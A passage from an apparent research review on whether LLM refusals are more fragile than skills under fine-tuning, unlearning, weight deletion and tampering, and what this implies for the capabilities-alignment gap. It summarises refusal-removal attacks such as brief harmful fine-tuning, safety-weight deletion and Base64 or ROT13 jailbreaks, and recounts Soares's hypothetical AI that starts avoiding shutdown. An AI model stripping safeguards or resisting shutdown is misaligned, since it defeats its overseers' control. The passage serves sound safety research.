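On this evidence, refusals look easier to remove than skills. Ten steps of harmful training were enough to remove refusals, with no data to protect other abilities. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. None of the unlearning experiments removed a skill with so little training and so little damage to other abilities.

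But harmful fine-tuning and unlearning require different changes to the model. A model trained to refuse harmful requests can already answer them, so harmful fine-tuning only has to switch it from one response it can write to another. Unlearning has to make the model worse at something, often without training it to produce anything else instead. For example, raising the model's error on a piece of code can push it toward any other text, including nonsense.

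A better comparison would be to train a model for ten steps to decline arithmetic problems. Like harmful fine-tuning, this would replace one response the model can already give with another. Its arithmetic score would probably collapse, because refusals can spread easily in a safety-trained model, as they did to harmless finance questions when Orgad and colleagues deleted weights from Llama-3.1-8B. Most of its other scores would probably hold. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with the same number of steps as a test of harmful fine-tuning.

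### How quickly do lost behaviors return?

Most of what a model loses in unlearning comes back after brief retraining. The table shows results from Xu and colleagues, who made Yi-6B forget the target text and then briefly retrained it. Each request is one batch of text to forget.

| Unlearning of Yi-6B | Target text, after unlearning | Other text, after unlearning | Target text, after retraining | Other text, after retraining |
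|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 65.5% | – | – |
| One request, other text protected | 71.0% | 58.5% | about 77% | about 65% |
| 100 requests, small steps | 16.8% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 100 requests, steps ten times as large | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 requests, influential weights only | 37.8% | 55.9% | 46.9% | 58.3% |

After 100 requests with small steps, the model seemed ruined, but retraining on the target text restored everything. With steps ten times as large, the damage was permanent and affected all the text. The last row comes closest to lasting, selective forgetting, but in that test Xu and colleagues retrained the model only on other text. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the target text was enough to restore performance.

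Retraining can restore lost knowledge even when the training data doesn't include it. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned a set of news articles and was then trained on general instructions to try to repair its ability to answer questions. Its MMLU score rose from 33.2% to 40.8%, and its score on questions about the forgotten articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1. The instructions were unlikely to contain that news, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise found that training on separate, harmless data tends to bring back forgotten content.

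*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) offers a reason. It compared a model's internal state before and after unlearning and found almost no change in the first two-thirds of the layers. The large differences were in the later layers, nearer the output. The model apparently still processed the sensitive material in much the same way and had mainly learned not to output it.

Retraining doesn't always fully restore unlearned knowledge. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), retrained models regained much of their programming knowledge but still had less than the original, and the gap was wider when they had unlearned 30% to 50% of the material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method whose effects last longer than those of three common methods, but not as long as if the model had never been trained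 on the data.

Harmful answers return in a similar way. Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights behind these answers and then fine-tuned the models on 30 harmful examples, which restored much of the ability. Some of the recovery was superficial. When asked to design a tool for writing fake reviews, a damaged model gave the tool a name and a one-sentence description, while an intact model given the same fine-tuning described the tool's features in detail. A judge model rated the answers' usefulness to a malicious user. The median for the intact models was 9 out of 10, and many more answers from the damaged models than from the intact ones scored between 1 and 4.

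*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that a capability should count as removed only if restoring it is about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it. This is a demanding standard, and almost none of these results come close to meeting it, except where the whole model was destroyed.

Safety training and unlearning both teach a model not to produce something it could otherwise produce, and a little further training undoes both. So harmful fine-tuning may remove refusals quickly because suppressed abilities are generally easy to bring back. That would still be a weakness of current safety training, but a little fine-tuning would also bring back the coding ability of a model trained to hide it.

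None of these groups measured how many examples it takes to restore refusals after harmful fine-tuning, so we can't say whether refusals return as quickly as skills do.

### Do models revert to their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. (This is a different group from the Ji and colleagues who masked units in Qwen3-8B.) They argue that models are "elastic", meaning that further training pulls them back toward the behavior they learned in pretraining, because pretraining used far more data than alignment did.

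Their argument treats a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned from a large dataset D₁ (pretraining) and a small one D₂ (alignment), and then a little new data is added. They derive that:

change in compression of D₂ ≈ k × change in compression of D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

The relation holds only up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, the new data should disturb the alignment behavior around 1,000 times as much as the pretrained behavior. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the soft spring stretches much farther than the stiff one.

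The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that each dataset follows a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, whereas fine-tuning normally uses only the new data and so doesn't directly reward retaining what the model learned in pretraining.

In one of two tests of the idea, researchers saved copies of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning, then trained later copies on earlier copies' responses and the reverse. Training later copies on earlier responses gave the lower error in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The gaps varied widely, from 0.159 against 0.202 to 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different text, and the earlier copies' responses may simply be easier to predict.

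In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster before leveling off. The drop was steeper in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a quick return to the pretrained state. But the bad examples were the opposite of the good ones, so the models may have been learning the new behavior rather than reverting to an old one. Training on neutral data would better separate the two explanations.

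The same pattern appeared when the "good" behavior was writing positive movie reviews, which has nothing to do with safety. If the account is right, a behavior's fragility depends on how much training it had and when, so skills learned in post-training should be fragile too. Chen and colleagues' results fit this only in part. Coding had a narrower basin than refusals in two of their three models, but in Qwen2.5-7B it survived the harmful fine-tuning that destroyed refusals. The amount of training can't be the whole explanation unless coding had much more of it than refusals did.

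### Freezing the weights behind refusals

If fine-tuning breaks refusals by changing the small set of safety-critical weights, freezing those weights should preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B chat on ordinary Alpaca examples while freezing the weights ranked most important for refusal. The table gives the attack success rate in ordinary use.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
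|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 29% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing 10% of the weights during fine-tuning made no difference. That set should include most of the weights whose deletion had broken refusals, because the best deletions came from roughly the top 5% of the refusal ranking. Even with 67% frozen, fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples raised the attack success rate to 0.85. Freezing helped noticeably only when fine-tuning used ten examples.

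Fine-tuning can therefore break refusals without changing the sparse set. Wei and colleagues suggest that it creates new routes around the existing safety mechanism. The unfrozen third of the model contains about two billion weights, and small changes to many of them can add up. So the number of weights whose deletion breaks refusals is a poor guide to how well refusals will survive fine-tuning.

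Some effects of fine-tuning depend on a small set of weights. Training a model on narrow bad advice, such as risky investment tips, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues deleted a sparse set of weights before this kind of training. The models still learned to give the narrow bad advice, but their misbehavior on other subjects fell in every condition. Deleting random weights of similar size didn't have this effect.

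### Tamper resistance in newer models

In *TamperBench*, the broadest recent test, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and five versions with added defenses. Most of the methods fine-tune the weights, and one alters the model's internal state instead. For each model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

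Every model had at least one setting that raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score depends partly on how specific and convincing an answer is, so vague answers score low. Under the limit on lost accuracy, a model that starts at 45% on MMLU-Pro keeps at least about 87% of its above-chance accuracy. Chen and colleagues found this asymmetry in one model, and these results extend it to many.

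When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on lost capability and searched only for the settings that produced the most harmful answers, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, leaving about 16% of its above-chance accuracy. Harmful training can therefore destroy skills as well as refusals. The results in which refusals broke but skills survived came from a search that rejected settings that reduced capability too much. Nobody has searched for training that ruins mathematics but leaves refusals intact.

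MMLU-Pro may also miss some of the damage. Hossain and colleagues report that when MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least a tenth, scores on other tests of skill did too in 79% to 89% of cases. Those figures don't show how often the other scores fell while MMLU-Pro held steady, which is when it would miss the damage.

The harmfulness score reflects more than lost refusals. After tampering, Qwen3-4B's base version, which has no post-training, scored 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the post-trained version. A base model has fewer refusals to lose, so some of the increase in its score probably comes from learning to answer questions properly.

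Ordinary fine-tuning did less damage than deliberate tampering. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B averaged 0.35 after training on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious training. Most defenses barely changed the score after malicious training. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 45% for the original model. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

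Defenses worked better against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps on data with 2% harmful examples, one defense cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, both of the defenses they had tuned this way left every model at 0.82 or higher.

Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests of one fine-tuning method with 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8B version, and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller version. Chen and colleagues found that larger models withstand more random noise, but this tolerance doesn't seem to protect refusals from training that targets them.

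## What does the comparison say about capabilities outrunning alignment?

The capability-alignment gap is a claim about what models do in new situations, especially as they become more capable. Experiments on weights measure how well behaviors survive damage or retraining. Inferring the gap from these experiments takes an argument along these lines:

1. A model's safety depends on a small set of removable weights.
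2. Its capabilities don't.
3. The difference arises because the model learned its capabilities more deeply than its safety.
4. Therefore, alignment lags behind capability.

Wei and colleagues defend a version of the first premise but don't draw the conclusion. They propose measuring a model's brittleness by the sparsity of its safety-critical weights, a "model-intrinsic metric" that researchers can calculate from the model itself. This would complement red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. They also suggest that sparsity may explain why cheap fine-tuning breaks refusals, though their own freezing experiment is evidence against this.

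Deletion experiments support the first premise for refusals, at least in the open models that researchers have searched. They also show that the second premise is false as stated, since deleting one super weight ruins nearly all of a model's skills, and deleting a selected set of weights ruins arithmetic while sparing most other abilities. The best evidence for the second premise comes from broad factual knowledge, which Orgad and colleagues couldn't isolate with the method that isolated harmful answers. Experiments with random noise and compression test whether safety is less robust than skills, which the third premise assumes, but they don't show how many weights a behavior needs.

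Fine-tuning bears on the third premise. Ji and colleagues give that premise some theoretical support by arguing that models revert to their pretraining, but their theorem isn't specific to safety. Its larger dataset can represent pretraining or just the main goal of alignment training, and its smaller one can represent a secondary goal. Chen and colleagues add that a model's basin widens gradually during pretraining, so the amount of training probably affects how much noise a behavior can withstand.

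The number of removable weights is a worse measure of depth, because a behavior can result from extensive training and still depend on very few weights, as super weights show.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would still require the assumption that behaviors which are easy to remove from the weights also generalize poorly. The best-known arguments about the gap don't rely on that assumption or on any experiments on weights.

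### Does capability generalize further than alignment?

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that capabilities will outrun alignment. He expects some AI system to eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He calls this leap a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's alignment won't keep up.

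Soares's reason is that capabilities "form something like an attractor well", a state that training tends to reach from many starting points. A system learns the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully from very different tasks, so learning any of them pushes it toward general competence. But a competent system could pursue almost any goal, and Soares sees nothing comparable that pushes its goals toward the ones its developers intended. He also expects competence to undermine safety training, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down.

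Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that passed on their genes, but the apes couldn't reason about genetic fitness, so they evolved hunger and sexual desire instead. Humans can reason about genetic fitness, but they didn't adopt it as their goal. They kept the desires and invented condoms, which let them have sex without passing on their genes.

He also imagines a company that trains an AI in video games, where it learns to pursue goals described in English and to let certain characters remove it from a game. It also learns to answer moral questions well. After its abilities improve sharply, some of the training still works, including the training not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. Presumably that training still works because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal. But the training to accept removal fails, and the system starts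 trying to avoid shutdown.

This story doesn't involve deleting weights, so a system could go wrong in this way even if its refusals were spread over half of its weights. Soares's attractor well also differs from the basins that Chen and colleagues measured. A basin surrounds a single trained model, whereas an attractor well is a tendency for many kinds of training to end in the same place. A model's refusals could therefore have a wide basin even if only deliberate safety training would have produced them.

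AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He cites another paper's remark that a reward model, which scores responses, usually generalizes better than the model that writes them. He argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it for themselves, and people rarely mistake a bad situation for a good one. He adds that a system can be cautious by assuming an outcome is bad when it is unsure, but no similar default helps when it doesn't know how to achieve something. And because people write so much about what they value, a language model learns human values during pretraining with little extra training.

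Millidge's other argument suggests that refusals might depend on few weights because they are simple, rather than because they were learned shallowly. A reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model. Millidge takes this as evidence that judging is easy for a model that already understands the world. He doesn't discuss refusals, but they might likewise need few weights of their own because the rest of the model already recognizes harmful requests.

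Millidge is mostly concerned with whether a model can understand and judge by human values, and Soares with whether it will act on them. Soares wrote in 2022 that a model's skill at answering moral questions is not much evidence either way. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in a system that acts partly on learned habits, and he warns that a system trained hard against a reward model could find and exploit the reward model's flaws.

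*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* supports Soares's position. It argues that neural networks' bias toward simple solutions helps competent behavior generalize more than it helps aligned behavior, and that confusion about what the supervisors want isn't the main obstacle. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them. It tries to reconcile the two positions, but its outlook remains mostly pessimistic.

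It is hard to say what evidence would settle the matter. Soares thinks that most of the advance warning he expects has already appeared, so today's skeptics may stay skeptical until it's too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify those levels in advance.

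Some jailbreaks offer more direct evidence about generalization than deletion does, because they change only the request. Orgad and colleagues describe attacks that write a harmful request in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as ordinary characters, or shift every letter 13 places along the alphabet. They connect these attacks with what *Jailbroken*, a 2023 paper, calls "mismatched generalization". If a model can decode such a request but doesn't refuse it, its reading ability has generalized to encoded text but its safety training hasn't. This is a small example of capabilities generalizing further than alignment, although it concerns refusals rather than the goals that Soares worries about.

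### Three readings of the experiments on weights

The case that safety is especially fragile rests mainly on fine-tuning. Ten steps of harmful training destroyed Qwen2.5-7B's refusals but left its other skills intact, and Hossain and colleagues found ways to do much the same to all 21 models they tested. Orgad and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. They conclude that safety training builds a gate that controls whether the model refuses but leaves the abilities behind it unchanged, and removing a gate should be easier than removing an ability. However, nobody has put the same effort into breaking a skill while keeping refusals intact.

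Alternatively, fragility may be a general trait of these networks. The argument that high-dimensional spaces contain ruinous directions applies to any behavior, and Chen and colleagues note that other researchers had already used it to explain why tiny changes to an input can fool a neural network. Chen and colleagues also group refusals with mathematics and coding, as specific abilities that later training adds to the basic ones from pretraining. If they are right, the important difference is between abilities learned early and those learned late, and coding may be as fragile as refusals. Even if all behaviors are fragile, though, some may be more fragile than others.

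Which behavior breaks first may also depend on the kind of change and its aim. The best evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, where random noise disabled coding before refusals, but harmful fine-tuning disabled refusals and spared coding. No fixed ranking of the two behaviors can explain both results, so this reading fits the evidence best. One test would be to briefly train a model to decline arithmetic. If refusals still broke more easily than several skills after equally determined attempts to remove each, the case that safety behavior is especially fragile would be much stronger.

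### How much should fragile refusals change anyone's mind?

A calculation with invented numbers shows why fragile safety is weak evidence by itself. Suppose someone thinks that a gap is 50% likely. They would expect to find that safety is fragile with a probability of 90% if there is a gap and 80% if there isn't, because other behaviors are fragile too and researchers have looked hard for ways to break refusals. Bayes' rule then gives:

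P(gap, given fragile safety) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The finding raises the probability only from 50% to 53%. What matters is the likelihood ratio, 0.9 / 0.8, which is close to 1.

A matched comparison of safety and skills could be more informative. This hypothetical example has 100 cases with a gap and 100 without, and the numbers in the table are also invented.

| Finding | Cases with a gap | Cases without a gap | Probability of a gap |
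|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is fragile | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| Safety is fragile, and more so than matched skills | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Safety is fragile, but no more so than matched skills | 30 | 60 | 33% |

Finding a difference under matched treatment raises the probability to 75%, and finding none lowers it to 33%. The 75% replaces the 53% because the matched result already includes the fact that safety is fragile.

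Most of the benefit disappears if the comparison isn't matched. Researchers who search harder for ways to break refusals than for ways to break skills will often find a difference even when there is no gap. If they found a difference in 50 of the 100 cases without a gap, instead of 20, finding one would raise the probability of a gap only to 55%. Much of the published evidence has this problem.

The example also assumes that robustness to weight changes is related to generalization. Someone who accepts Soares's argument might think that refusals are just as likely to prove easier to break than skills whether or not capabilities generalize further than alignment. For that person, even a perfectly matched experiment with that result would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and wouldn't change their view.

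### Reliable switches and determined attackers

A safety mechanism can be easy to remove and still work reliably. For example, Llama-2 7B chat refused all 100 harmful requests in ordinary use before Wei and colleagues deleted anything.

Chen and colleagues give a reason to think that weak points in the weights matter even when nobody changes the weights. A model begins by multiplying its input x by a matrix of weights W. Changing the weights by δ_W produces Wx + δ_W x, and changing the input by δ_x produces Wx + Wδ_x. If the two results are equal, the rest of the model's computation is the same. They argue that whenever a change to this matrix would break the model, some change to the input would also break it. This could explain why models are vulnerable to jailbreaks as well as to fine-tuning.

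But users can enter only tokens, and the damaging input may not correspond to any token, so Chen and colleagues call this part of their analysis heuristic. This part also covers only the first layer, whereas Wei and colleagues deleted weights throughout the network. If the argument is correct, it applies to skills as well as refusals.

Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether sparse safety-critical weights predict failures in use. Wei and colleagues measured two models from the same family, too few to show whether models with sparser safety weights are easier to jailbreak. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* provides a little support for their metric, because training designed to make refusals harder to disable also made those refusals harder to separate from skills.

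Refusal is also only a small part of alignment. Soares worries about systems that resist shutdown or deceive their operators, and the deletion experiments didn't measure either. Even two kinds of harmful output can depend on different weights. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights behind harmful answers, emergent misalignment didn't decrease. They had to search separately for the weights to delete to reduce it.

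Alignment training may itself produce this easy separation, as the OLMo-3 checkpoints suggest for harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues also found that the separation was clearer in larger models and correlated strongly with how much a model refused. If separability were treated as a sign of weak alignment, the models with the most safety training would be rated worst.

Separability can help developers remove harmful answers, but it can also help attackers remove refusals. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest training models so that their safety-critical weights are hard to isolate. Orgad and colleagues would rather target the mechanism that produces harmful answers than leave it in place and strengthen refusals.

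The asymmetry matters for security even if it isn't evidence of a gap between capabilities and alignment. An attacker who has a model's weights needs only one method that removes refusals and leaves the useful skills intact. That method is enough even if random noise would break the model's coding before its refusals, or if arithmetic is as easy to delete as refusals are.

Wei and colleagues argue that publishing their deletion method added little risk, because a version of Llama-2 without safety training was already available and fine-tuning was a cheap way to remove refusals. Ji and colleagues warn that if methods for reversing alignment improve, the cost of jailbreaking will fall sharply and releasing weights openly will favor attackers more. Keeping the weights private doesn't remove the risk entirely, because companies such as OpenAI have let customers fine-tune models through an online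 service, where they can influence how the weights change without seeing them.

A security weakness and a gap also need different remedies. To address the weakness, companies can guard their weights, screen customers' fine-tuning data, and try to make refusals harder to remove. These measures wouldn't help in Soares's scenario, where nobody tampers with the weights and the system's own growing competence defeats its safety training. Conversely, a model that refuses harmful requests in every new language, format and subject could still lose its refusals after ten steps of harmful fine-tuning.
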